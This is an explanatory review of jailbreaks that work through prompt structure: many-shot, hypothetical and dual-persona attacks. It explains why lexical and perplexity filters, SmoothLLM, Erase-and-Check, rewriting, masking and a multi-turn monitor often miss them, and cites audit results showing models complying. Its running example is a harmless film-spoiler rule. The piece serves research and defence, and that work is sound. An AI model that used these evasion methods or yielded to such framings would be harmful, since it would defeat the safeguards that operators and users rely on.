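# Jailbreaks that work through structure and framing: many-shot, hypothetical and dual-persona attacks, and how they are detected

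## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and the difference between wording and structure

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce something forbidden by its safety training or by its operator, whoever deploys the model in a product. Some jailbreaks are easy to spot because they contain a run of gibberish or a stock phrase that has circulated online for years. Others read like ordinary prose and work through the structure of the whole prompt. Many-shot attacks put a long forged conversation before the request, hypothetical attacks set the request in a story or a supposition, and dual-persona attacks ask for the answer to come from a second character who supposedly has no rules.

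As a harmless example of a jailbreak, suppose a streaming service runs an assistant that may talk about any film in the catalogue but must never reveal how one ends. Anyone who gets the assistant to reveal an ending has jailbroken it.

### What a chat model receives

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a response, the surrounding software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once. Many-shot attacks depend on a long context window, which has room for hundreds of example exchanges before a question.

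A model receives a conversation as one continuous stream of tokens, which special markers divide into roles. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what each role is for. The system role holds the operator's instructions, such as the streaming service's rule about endings. The user role holds what the person types, and the assistant role holds the model's earlier replies. The tool role holds material from outside, such as a web page that the model has fetched. System text has more authority than user text, and the model should use tool text as information, not as instructions. It should trust assistant text and continue from it.

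Developers train models to respect this order, but nothing in the computation enforces it. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, contrasts language models with databases, where instructions and data differ in kind and a programmer can keep them permanently separate. He writes that inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

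Safety training adjusts the same probabilities. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developers train it further to refuse harmful requests. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. Operators then add their own rules in the system prompt. Safety training changes the model's parameters, while the rule about film endings is just more text in the context window.

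Research on jailbreaks often reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced the forbidden content. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), an audit of six jailbreak defences, used a safety classifier as the judge and had three people recheck a subset of its labels. With no defence in place, Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 of the audit's 100 single-message attacks, a rate of 24%. The rate depends on the judge and the prompts as well as the model, so figures from different papers can seldom be compared directly.

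The other number is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The streaming assistant would over-refuse if it declined to say whether a film suits a six-year-old just because the question touches on the plot. A filter that blocked every message would bring the attack success rate to zero but make the product useless. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) therefore also measured refusals in *Rapid Response*, a study of how quickly defences can adapt to new jailbreaks. They ran their defended models on real ChatGPT queries from the WildChat dataset, which they had screened for inappropriate content, and counted how many the models refused.

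### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

Simon Willison, the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in 2022, objects to the common practice of using it interchangeably with "jailbreak". *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison, 2024) separates the two by target. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection attacks an application that joins its developer's trusted prompt to text from an untrusted source. By Willison's test, an attack that doesn't involve such joining is not prompt injection.

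David C gives the example of recruitment software that instructs a model to score a CV. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model treats that sentence as an instruction. This is prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because nobody has extracted dangerous content. The reverse case is a jailbreak without prompt injection, in which a user gets a model with no system prompt or documents to act against its safety training.

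Willison (2025) acknowledges in *Prompt injection*, the series that contains the post, that jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap because many chat applications implement their safety features as a system prompt. In the streaming assistant, the application joins the rule about endings, a trusted string, to the user's message, an untrusted one. A user who argues the assistant out of its rule has therefore carried out both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. If the developer had trained the same rule into the model and left the system prompt empty, the same message would be only a jailbreak.

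Official taxonomies do not all separate jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complains that NIST, the US standards agency, files jailbreaking under direct prompt injection. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, the OWASP list for 2025 and MITRE ATLAS, two catalogues of attacks for security teams, also class it as a form of prompt injection. The distinction matters in practice because a detector trained on known jailbreaks may well let through a politely worded email asking an assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a stranger. Nothing in that email resembles a jailbreak, and the harm depends entirely on what the application can do.

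The simplest convention is to use "jailbreak" for an attack's result, which is forbidden output, and "prompt injection" for its route, in which the model treats untrusted text as an instruction. Under this convention, one input can be both.

Ye and colleagues draw the line by role, and their version settles most cases for the three families. They define prompt injection as low-privilege content taking over the authority of a higher-privilege role. An attack that hijacks a model through a tool output always qualifies. A message that a user types qualifies only if it impersonates a higher role, for instance by imitating a system prompt or by faking a history in which the assistant has already complied. On this reading a many-shot attack typed into a chat window is prompt injection as well as a jailbreak, because its forged replies borrow the standing of the assistant role. A hypothetical question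 makes no such pretence. It is a user's request in a user's message, and so it is a jailbreak alone. The same goes for a dual-persona prompt, unless it also poses as a message from the operator. (Willison's test would add both to prompt injection wherever the broken rule sits in a system prompt, as it does at the streaming service.)

An attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection when its text arrives in a document. Suppose an assistant that must not reveal a film's ending fetches a fan's web page to answer a question about the cast, and the page contains a request for a short scene in which two characters discuss the ending. If the assistant writes the scene, the attack is an injection because text with no authority has steered the assistant, and a jailbreak because the assistant has revealed the ending. The same applies to many-shot and dual-persona attacks. Test results for attacks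 in user prompts do not automatically apply to attacks in documents, or vice versa. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a jailbreak detector, limits its threat model to prompts that users submit directly and excludes injection through retrieved documents, tools and agent environments.

### When the wording is not the weapon

The easiest way to screen prompts is lexical matching, which flags a prompt by the words, phrases or character patterns it contains. David C warns against relying on this for prompt injection, since an attacker can rephrase a blocked sentence in endless ways. But lexical matching and related statistical methods have had real success against one kind of jailbreak, the machine-optimised suffix.

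The best-known attack of this kind is GCG, short for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It leaves the forbidden request in plain view and appends a string of tokens that an optimisation program has selected because they make the model more likely to comply. The string usually looks like nonsense, and perplexity puts a number on that impression. For a text of *n* tokens, with P the probability that a reference model gives each token after the ones before it,

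$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

If the reference model gave every token a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Pratap and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which nearly 90% of GCG strings had a perplexity above 1,000. Small changes also tend to break the strings. SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly alters characters in several copies of the prompt, reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% in published tests when it altered a tenth of the characters. Because the GCG string sits in one place, a defence can also remove it, leaving the plain request, which an ordinary safety filter should recognise as harmful.

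A structural attack has none of these weaknesses. Pratap and colleagues, who call such attacks "semantic", define them by two conditions. The prompt must be fluent natural language with perplexity in the range of ordinary text, and it must contain no compact sequence of tokens whose removal would neutralise it, because the adversarial content lies in the meaning of the whole prompt. They designed their audit around this difference between the two kinds of attack, and found that none of the defences they tried on single-message attacks gave consistent protection.

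"Structure" has another meaning in this literature. Yin and colleagues call prompts "structure-heavy" when they consist of code, ciphers or symbolic puzzles that the model must reassemble. These prompts are easy to notice, and most would fail the fluency condition.

Automated attacks can also be structural, so the useful contrast is between structural attacks and optimised suffixes in particular, rather than between attacks written by people and by machines. Pratap and colleagues group GCG with two other automated methods, AutoDAN and PAIR, and describe the output of all three as statistically unusual. But Peng and colleagues, in their survey of earlier work, report that genetic search (AutoDAN's approach) and refinement by an attacking language model (PAIR's) both produce low-perplexity prompts that can get past a perplexity filter. Their account is more convincing, at least for PAIR, because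 a language model writes its prompts.

The second condition is also better treated as a matter of degree. If the pretext is a single clause saying that the question is for a novel, deleting it leaves a bare request that the model would probably refuse, so under a strict reading of the definition the prompt is not structural. In a longer prompt, the pretext runs through the characters, the setting and the form of the answer, and no single cut removes it. Even the one-line pretext differs from a GCG suffix in a way that matters to a defender, because it is as fluent as the surrounding text and no statistical anomaly shows where to cut.

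### The three families

Yin and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and reorganise how the prompt expresses it. Here, "goal" means the thing requested in a prompt, and "framing" means the setting or pretext for the request. With the streaming assistant, the goal is always the ending of the film.

A many-shot jailbreak places a large number of forged exchanges, called shots, before the real request. In each shot, an assistant complies with a forbidden request. An attack on the streaming assistant would use a long transcript in which an assistant gives away the ending of one film after another, followed by a question about the film the attacker cares about. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, and its effectiveness grows roughly as a power law in the number of shots.

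Hypothetical framing presents the forbidden request as fiction, supposition or scholarship. If the model must not reveal a film's ending, the user might ask for a short story in which two friends argue over the final scene, or for an essay on how the closing minutes resolve the film's themes, both of which would have to contain the ending.

A dual-persona attack asks the model to answer twice, once as itself and once as a second character without its limits. The streaming assistant would politely refuse as usual, but it would also answer as a fictional film buff who has no rule about endings and reveals everything. "Dual-persona" is a descriptive label, not a settled technical term. Pratap and colleagues would classify such a prompt as role-playing and persona injection, while Yin and colleagues would group it with hypothetical framing under "manual and discourse-driven" jailbreaks. Neither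 paper distinguishes prompts that ask for two voices from those that ask for one unrestricted character.

### Many-shot prompts and the limits of the definition

Many-shot attacks meet both of Pratap and colleagues' conditions. The forged exchanges are fluent, and deleting any one of several hundred leaves the rest in place. But a plain many-shot prompt aimed at dangerous content is full of the material that safety filters are built to catch, because every shot shows an assistant producing harmful output.

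Peng and colleagues encountered this when they built their benchmark. Each of their three target models sat behind an input classifier, Meta's Llama-Guard-2-8B, a separate model that examines a prompt before the target's answer can go out. Plain many-shot prompts had an attack success rate of zero. To get a many-shot attack worth studying, they altered it until the classifier let it pass, but even then it never succeeded against GPT-4o, one of the three targets.

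The finding is weak evidence about input classifiers in general, because it rests on a few lines of an appendix, with only one named classifier and no count of the prompts. It is still easy to believe. Llama-Guard-2-8B can process only 8,192 tokens, so Peng and colleagues cut the middle out of longer prompts. With hundreds of similar exchanges in a prompt, the beginning and end would still have contained plenty to flag.

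Pratap and colleagues describe many-shot jailbreaking differently, as a case in which each turn may be harmless and the intent shows only across the whole conversation. That description fits decomposition attacks, which split a harmful goal into innocent-looking questions. Their test prompts include decomposition but list no many-shot family. Peng and colleagues built and ran many-shot prompts, so their account is the one to trust. Many-shot jailbreaking is structural because its effect comes from the accumulation of examples and not from any particular phrase, but in its plain form it can be fully visible in the text of the prompt.

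How easily a many-shot jailbreak can be detected depends on the rule it targets. A transcript about weapons contains hundreds of passages that a general safety classifier could flag. If the transcript instead shows an assistant giving away film endings, against a streaming service's rule, it contains nothing such a classifier is designed to flag, and only a filter built for that rule would stop it.

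## Why filters that examine wording miss these attacks

The streaming service might begin with a filter that blocks any message containing "ending", "spoiler", "last scene" or one of a few dozen variants. This filter would block a customer who writes that she hates spoilers and only wants to know whether the film is too frightening for her son. Another customer might ask for a letter from the heroine to her sister, dated a week after the events of the film. That message would pass because it contains no listed word, but a good letter would have to mention how the film ended.

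Adding "letter" and "sister" to the list would block ordinary questions about films that feature letters or sisters, and the next customer could avoid both words by asking for the villain's obituary. The filter only checks for listed words, so it can't detect what an answer would reveal, which is what the rule is about.

Researchers have proposed much stronger defences that still work on a prompt's wording. Perplexity filters measure how improbable a prompt is. SmoothLLM adds random typos, Erase-and-Check deletes the end of the prompt, and two smoothing methods rewrite the prompt or mask parts of it. All do well against GCG suffixes, but each depends on an assumption about where the harmful part of a prompt is or what it looks like.

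### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter blocks a prompt if its perplexity under a reference model exceeds a threshold. A windowed version applies the same test to each short stretch of the prompt, so that a long fluent message cannot mask a short stretch of gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions on GCG attacks against five models, and at most 1% of the attacks got past either one. They then optimised the attack suffixes for low perplexity as well as for compliance. The plain filter missed nearly all of the new suffixes, but the windowed filter still caught about 80%, and lowering the perplexity further made the attack ineffective. An optimiser evidently has difficulty producing a string that is both fluent and effective.

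A perplexity filter can miss a hypothetical question written by a person. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2, a small older model, and found that the best single threshold was close to 1,000. Single words, program code and foreign phrases can also score that high, so they trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length together. In their test set, it caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks and none of the 23 human-written ones. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a replication of their work, found that most of the human-written jailbreaks have a perplexity between 20 and 60, much like normal text, so no threshold can separate them from ordinary messages.

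The same pattern appears in prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that produces readable text.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) uses GPT-2's perplexity scores to illustrate the problem. "This film is good" scores 137, "This film is bad" scores 237, and "This film is goodd", with a typo, scores 1,045. Reversing the meaning changes the score far less than the typo does, and a filter with a threshold of 1,000 would block only the sentence with the typo.

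Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a standard collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests pass. This is sensible, because the filter only has to catch the suffix and the model can refuse the plain request by itself. But passing the filter is no evidence that a prompt is harmless. The filter also blocks some harmless instructions, about 6% with the plain version and 9% with the windowed version, averaged over the five models.

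### SmoothLLM: random typos and a vote

SmoothLLM exploits the fragility of optimised suffixes. It makes *N* copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fraction *q* of the characters in each copy, and has the model answer all of them. A judge labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, derive a guarantee from one assumption about the suffix. They call a suffix *k*-unstable if the attack fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change, and succeeds otherwise. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The probability that the defence succeeds is then

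$$\mathrm{DSP} = \sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time if each copy has an 80% chance of being harmless (α = 0.8), but only 3.3% of the time if that chance is 20%, because a majority vote makes the likelier outcome even more likely. In the tests on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the average attack was 168 characters long, including a 95-character suffix. Changing a tenth of the characters alters 16, of which about nine fall in the suffix. If five changes are enough to break the suffix, nearly every copy is harmless.

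The request for a letter to the heroine's sister has no suffix. A model could still read it with sixteen typos and write the letter. The theorem's condition doesn't hold here because breaking the attack takes more changes than SmoothLLM makes, so α and the guaranteed protection are both zero. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) offers a probabilistic version of the certificate, but it still models an attack as a goal followed by an adversarial suffix.

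SmoothLLM may help against fluent attacks even where the proof does not apply. Robey and colleagues also tested it against PAIR, which uses a language model to write its prompts. SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 and on Vicuna, an open chat model, and cut the rate on GPT-3.5 by a factor of 29. However, it requires *N* times as many model calls, and the typos it adds also worsen performance on normal tasks. At a setting of 5% and 20 copies, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

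### Erase-and-Check: deleting the tail

Erase-and-Check needs a separate safety filter that can recognise a plainly worded harmful request. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, deletes the last token and runs the filter again, and continues until it has deleted *d* tokens. If the filter flags any version, Erase-and-Check blocks the prompt.

The guarantee follows almost immediately. Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request *P* and appends a suffix *s* of at most *d* tokens. One of the shortened versions must then be *P* itself, so Erase-and-Check (EC) catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches the bare request:

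$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{EC}(P+s)] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{filter}(P)] \qquad \text{for every } s \text{ with } |s|\le d$$

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) certified a detection rate of 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the task. These rates hold for any suffix of the certified length, including new ones. The harmful requests in the data averaged only 16 tokens.

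Erase-and-Check deletes words from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If a customer asks how the film ends and adds a line of gibberish, deleting the gibberish exposes the question. If the customer instead tries to get the ending by asking for the heroine's letter, the deletions leave a request for a letter to her sister, then for a letter, then a fragment. None of these versions asks for the ending, and the shorter ones are even less suspicious than the original. The method also fails on a many-shot prompt, because the real question comes last and is deleted first, which leaves the forged exchanges. If the filter flags those exchanges, it would have flagged them without any deletion.

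Kumar and colleagues also describe a version that deletes a block of text from anywhere in the prompt, which could in principle remove a pretext at the start. For a prompt of 400 tokens with a pretext of up to 300, it would have to check about 75,000 shortened prompts, and each check could wrongly flag an innocent message. A third version allows for adversarial tokens scattered through the prompt, but even with the small classifier, covering six such tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. All three versions work only if a recognisable harmful request remains after the right tokens are deleted.

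### Rewriting and masking

Rewriting the prompt is a more promising idea, because it can change a framing as well as a suffix. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces SmoothLLM's typos with seven kinds of rewriting, including paraphrase, summary and translation into French. A small trained network chooses which kinds to apply to each prompt, the model answers the rewritten copies, and the method takes a vote over the answers. It assumes that rewriting can preserve the meaning of harmless requests while disrupting attacks.

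The defence greatly reduced the success rate of PAIR's fluent prompts, from 100% to 20% on Vicuna, from 86% to 24% on Llama 2 and from 92% to 28% on GPT-3.5. The network had trained on other PAIR prompts, which probably helped. But when PAIR attacked the defended Vicuna directly, it succeeded only 34% of the time, against 76% without the defence. In the same comparison, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 92% to only about 60%, a much weaker result than in its own paper.

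Ji and colleagues suggest that summarising works because it can remove the fictional context. In their example, a character must commit a crime in a world where crime is legal and untraceable. The summary drops the claim about legality but keeps the character, the story and the crime. A rewrite is likely to help when the framing can be separated from the request. Suppose a customer explains at length that he is the director's nephew and has permission to know everything, then asks how the film ends. A summary may reduce this to the bare question, which the assistant will refuse. Summarising is less likely to help with the request for the heroine's letter, because the summary would still contain that request.

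PAIR succeeded even less often against Erase-and-Check in these tests, between 0% and 12% of the time, probably because its prompts named the crime, so the safety filter could recognise it whether or not anything had been erased. But Erase-and-Check sharply reduced Vicuna's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary helpfulness, from 86.9% to 62.8%, while the trained rewriting method kept it at 84.4%.

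Ji and colleagues also found that suffix attacks and framing attacks are less distinct than these defences assume. They had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, and it turned 83 of the suffixes into readable instructions, such as a request for role-play or for an answer as computer code. Human evaluators then saw a model's response with two candidate paraphrases and picked the right one 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the gibberish suffixes apparently work by conveying a framing that people cannot read.

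Masking hides random words in the input and has the model fill the gaps before it answers. The method comes from text classification, where *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) used it to make labels more stable when an attacker alters the input, and deleted the masks when there were too many to fill sensibly. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) applied the method to jailbreaks that had already worked on Vicuna. It reduced their success, but no certificate covers this use.

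When gibberish is masked, the surrounding text gives no clue to the original, so the model replaces it with something ordinary. A fluent prompt is much easier to restore. If the words "letter" and "sister" were masked, the model might produce a postcard from the heroine to her mother that still contained the ending.

### Six defences on six models

Pratap and colleagues tested all these methods, along with a monitor for longer conversations, on fluent attacks. They used six open-weight models with between 14 and 35 billion parameters, run on a local workstation. Most of the 100 single-message prompts came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and the researchers designed some themselves. Including repeated settings and multi-turn conversations, their audit contains 13,800 records. Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down each defence's assumption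 and the pattern they expected if fluent attacks violated it.

The table gives the percentage of single-message attacks that succeeded.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Masking | Rewriting | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Phi-4 | 24 | 38 | 20 | 36 | 32 | 11 |
| Granite 4.1 | 56 | 49 | 43 | 28 | 62.5 | 52 |
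| OLMo 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mean** | **13.33** | **15.17** | **13.16** | **10.66** | **16.00** | **11.53** |

No defence changed the mean attack success rate by more than 2.7 percentage points. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence. Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences sometimes make models less safe, and they highlight Phi-4, whose attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM (p ≈ 0.03). They hypothesise that the typos SmoothLLM inserts disrupt the surface text on which the model learned to refuse.

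The table doesn't support that conclusion well. As published, Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter either block a prompt or pass it on unchanged, so neither can turn a refusal into compliance. Yet five of the 11 increases occurred with these two defences, including DeepSeek-R1's rise from 0% to 11%. Something else must have changed between runs, such as the random choice of tokens in the models' answers or a detail of the set-up.

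The perplexity column shows roughly how large this variation was. The perplexity detector flagged nothing, so the column should match the baseline, but Gemma 4's rate rose from 0% to 5% and Phi-4's fell from 24% to 11%. However, a "token-ratio heuristic", which the paper does not explain, filtered 803 of the 3,000 records. If the heuristic blocked those prompts, it could explain Phi-4's fall but not Gemma's rise. Either way, Phi-4's rate fell by 13 points without a single perplexity detection, almost as much as the 14 points that the audit attributes to SmoothLLM. A p-value of 0.03 is also unremarkable among 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

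The largest change in the table is an improvement on Granite 4.1, where masking cut the attack success rate from 56% to 28%. This difference is too large to blame on the number of comparisons (p < 0.001). Pratap and colleagues think that masking sometimes removes enough of a role-play set-up to help a weakly aligned model. They treat the overall effect as noise because Phi-4 got worse under the same defence. That seems fair for a defence someone has to rely on, though the strong Granite result is worth repeating. Errors also ended 43 of the 600 masking conversations early.

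Four of the six models refused every single-message attack even without a defence, so nearly all the evidence about whether a defence reduces harm comes from Phi-4 and Granite. All 80 successes in the 600 baseline attempts were against those two models, which is why the mean success rate was only 13.33%. The other four may have refused so consistently because their developers trained them on publicly circulating jailbreaks, so a new framing might work better against them. In this test, the choice of model affected the results far more than the choice of defence.

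#### Erasure depth and the zero detections

In the audit, attacks against Erase-and-Check succeeded 13.16% of the time whether the defence deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average). Pratap and colleagues had predicted that the rate would stay the same, because these prompts are harmful as a whole and have no harmful core for deletion to expose. But identical rates mean 79 successes in 600 attempts at each depth, which is suspicious because fresh answers would be unlikely to give the same total three times when other columns vary so much. The researchers may have reused one set of answers for all three depths. If so, the result shows only that deeper deletion blocked no more of the successful attacks, which still fits the prediction.

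In 283 of the 1,800 records, every shortened version was recorded as unsafe, yet the audit counts 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Kumar and colleagues' algorithm blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged, so it should not have missed any of them. Either the audit ran the method differently or "unsafe" refers to something other than the filter's verdict.

The perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records and let through 346 successful jailbreaks. The records came from running the same 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds between 2 and 10, whereas Alon and Kamfonas used a threshold of about 1,000. Ordinary prose usually has a perplexity well above 10, so a filter that applied those thresholds to perplexity itself would have blocked almost everything. The detector must have measured something else, presumably a ratio, so this result does not directly test the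 published filter. Better evidence comes from Alon and Kamfonas's own results, in which the filter caught none of 23 human-written jailbreaks, and from the replication of their scores.

The audit's finding that rewriting slightly increased attack success is harder to reconcile with earlier work, in which Ji and colleagues used rewriting to cut PAIR's success by more than two thirds. One possible reason is that the attacks differ. The audit's printed example is a long role-play with a cast of characters, a backstory and rules about the form of the answer, so much more framing can survive a rewrite. The configuration may matter too. The audit's settings list seven rewritten copies per prompt but no trained network to choose among them, and when Ji and colleagues chose rewrites at random, PAIR still succeeded between 38% and 46% of the time. Rewriting probably helps against some framed requests,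 but it can't guarantee protection when the framing is part of the request's meaning.

### A monitor for whole conversations

The sixth defence reads a conversation as it grows and can stop it after any turn. Pratap and colleagues tested it on four-turn decomposition attacks. For example, a customer might ask the streaming assistant who appears in the last ten minutes, where that part is set, who is wearing black and whose name is on the headstone.

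The published monitor did not specify how to add up evidence across turns, so they used a standard statistical rule called CUSUM. Each turn *i* gets a score ℓ, which is positive if the turn looks more like part of an attack than like ordinary conversation and negative if it looks less so. The running total is

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i), \qquad G_0 = 0$$

and the monitor stops the conversation when the total reaches a set threshold. The rule detects a change about as quickly as possible, provided that attack turns push the total up on average and ordinary turns push it down. In a decomposition attack each question looks ordinary, so the total never gets far from zero.

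Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 (42.1%) ended in a successful jailbreak, and the monitor missed 2,220 (87.9%) of those. It raised an alarm slightly more often when the attack failed (15.1% of conversations) than when it succeeded (12.1%). DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single-message prompts, was jailbroken in 75.7% of its conversations. OLMo 3.1 was the most resistant model, at 5.0%.

These figures are far below the 93% defence success rate that the monitor's developers reported on their own benchmark, but the comparison is not entirely fair to the developers. Pratap and colleagues chose the stopping rule. Half of the records used a keyword scorer, which has the same weakness as the streaming service's word list, and the other half used a language model. The audit pools the two, so it doesn't show how well the language model did alone. Pratap and colleagues call separate results for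 the two scorers the most important follow-up to this part of the work.

Some conversations that did not end in a jailbreak may still have been attempts, so the 15.1% does not measure how often the monitor would interrupt innocent customers. The audit had no run of the same conversations without the monitor, so it cannot show whether the monitor reduced the number of jailbreaks. It does show that a model's record on single messages is a poor guide to its behaviour over several turns.

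### What the audit left out

Pratap and colleagues report results by model and defence, not by type of attack, so we can't tell from their figures whether hypothetical framings got through more often than personas. They also assumed that the attacker doesn't know which defence is in use. An adaptive attack, designed with that knowledge, could only do as well or better, so this assumption favours the defences.

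For anyone running a product, a more important omission is the output classifier, which examines the model's answer instead of the prompt. Pratap and colleagues excluded output classifiers because they wanted to test the assumptions behind input defences. The streaming service could use one to compare each answer with a summary of the plot. The heroine's letter would then be much easier to catch than the request for it, because the letter has to contain the ending.

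## Many-shot jailbreaks and learning from examples in the prompt

Suppose a parent pastes a list of film titles into a chat, each followed by the word "green" or "red", and ends with a title that has no colour. The parent never explains the colours, but all the green films suit small children and none of the red ones do. A capable language model will usually work out the rule and give the last film the right colour. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. The model's parameters don't change, so it won't apply the rule in a new conversation without the list.

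More examples usually help. After two films, the colours could stand for length or for whether the parent enjoyed the film, but few rules still fit after twenty.

A many-shot jailbreak relies on the same ability. The attacker fills the prompt with hundreds of forged exchanges, or shots, in which an assistant gives away film endings. The simplest way for the streaming assistant to continue the pattern is to give away the next ending too.

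Researchers had already tried this attack with a handful of shots. Using hundreds became practical when context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million during 2023.

### The founding study

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues tested the attack on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 (70B) and the small open model Mistral 7B. Some tests used requests for help with harmful activities, such as spreading disinformation. Others used yes-or-no personality questions, where the harmful answer was the one a psychopath might give, or ordinary questions, where the harmful answer was an insult. The researchers ran most of the experiments on Claude 2.0 and compared the developers' models on the personality questions.

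The paper's main result is that the attack on Claude 2.0 never worked with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256, though the detailed results are less clear-cut. For the requests for harmful help, the largest prompts had 205 shots and nearly 70,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of those requests that succeeded.

| Shots | Violent or hateful content | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
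|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Even at 205 shots, most requests for violent or hateful content failed, although success rates were still rising. Insults took far fewer shots, with Claude 2.0 insulting the user more than half the time after about 8. Five shots therefore probably had some effect on that test, so the headline fits the harmful requests better.

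With around 128 shots, every model tested gave psychopathic answers to the personality questions close to 100% of the time. The effect is therefore not specific to one developer's training, but this result is a poor measure of danger, since the model only has to answer "yes" or "no".

Claude 2.0 itself judged the responses to the harmful requests, using a prompt with about a dozen labelled examples. Its judgments matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 responses. Part of the team also repeated the work independently, with separate code, on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 shots, the attack succeeded on 31% of the requests to Claude 2.0, compared with 2% for PAIR, the best of the earlier attacks HarmBench's developers tried on that model.

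The shots do not have to cover the subject of the final request, as long as they are varied. When Anil and colleagues took all the shots from one unrelated category, the attack failed. A broad mix that left out only the target category still worked, though usually less well than shots on the subject itself. Similarly, if every film on the list of coloured films were a cartoon, a model would have little reason to apply the rule to a western.

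Later models seem harder to attack this way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found success rates of about 10% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. With 256 shots, the rates were 10.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Two small open models were much more vulnerable, with rates of up to 63.5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 39.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B on HarmBench. The shot counts for the Llama and Qwen figures are uncertain, because the main results table lists them as 32-shot results but a later passage places them at 64 and 256 shots.

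### The power law

A success rate is an imprecise measure when an attack rarely works. If none of 256 attempts succeeds, the true chance could be one in a thousand or one in a billion. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, whether or not it would have written one.

They reported this as a negative log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability with the sign reversed. A probability of 100% gives 0, 50% gives about 0.69 and 1% gives about 4.6, so a lower number means a more effective attack. Averaged over many requests, the measure followed a simple law:

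$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})\big] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here *n* is the number of shots. *C* sets the height of the curve and equals its value at one shot if *K* is zero. The exponent α sets how quickly extra shots take effect, because each doubling of *n* multiplies the first term by 2 to the power −α. *K* is a floor that remains however long the prompt is. For example, if *K* were 1, the probability in this calculation could not exceed about 37%.

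When *K* is zero, taking logarithms of both sides turns the law into a straight line:

$$\log(\text{negative log-likelihood}) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

On a graph with logarithmic axes, *C* fixes the intercept, where the line starts, and α fixes the slope, how steeply it falls.

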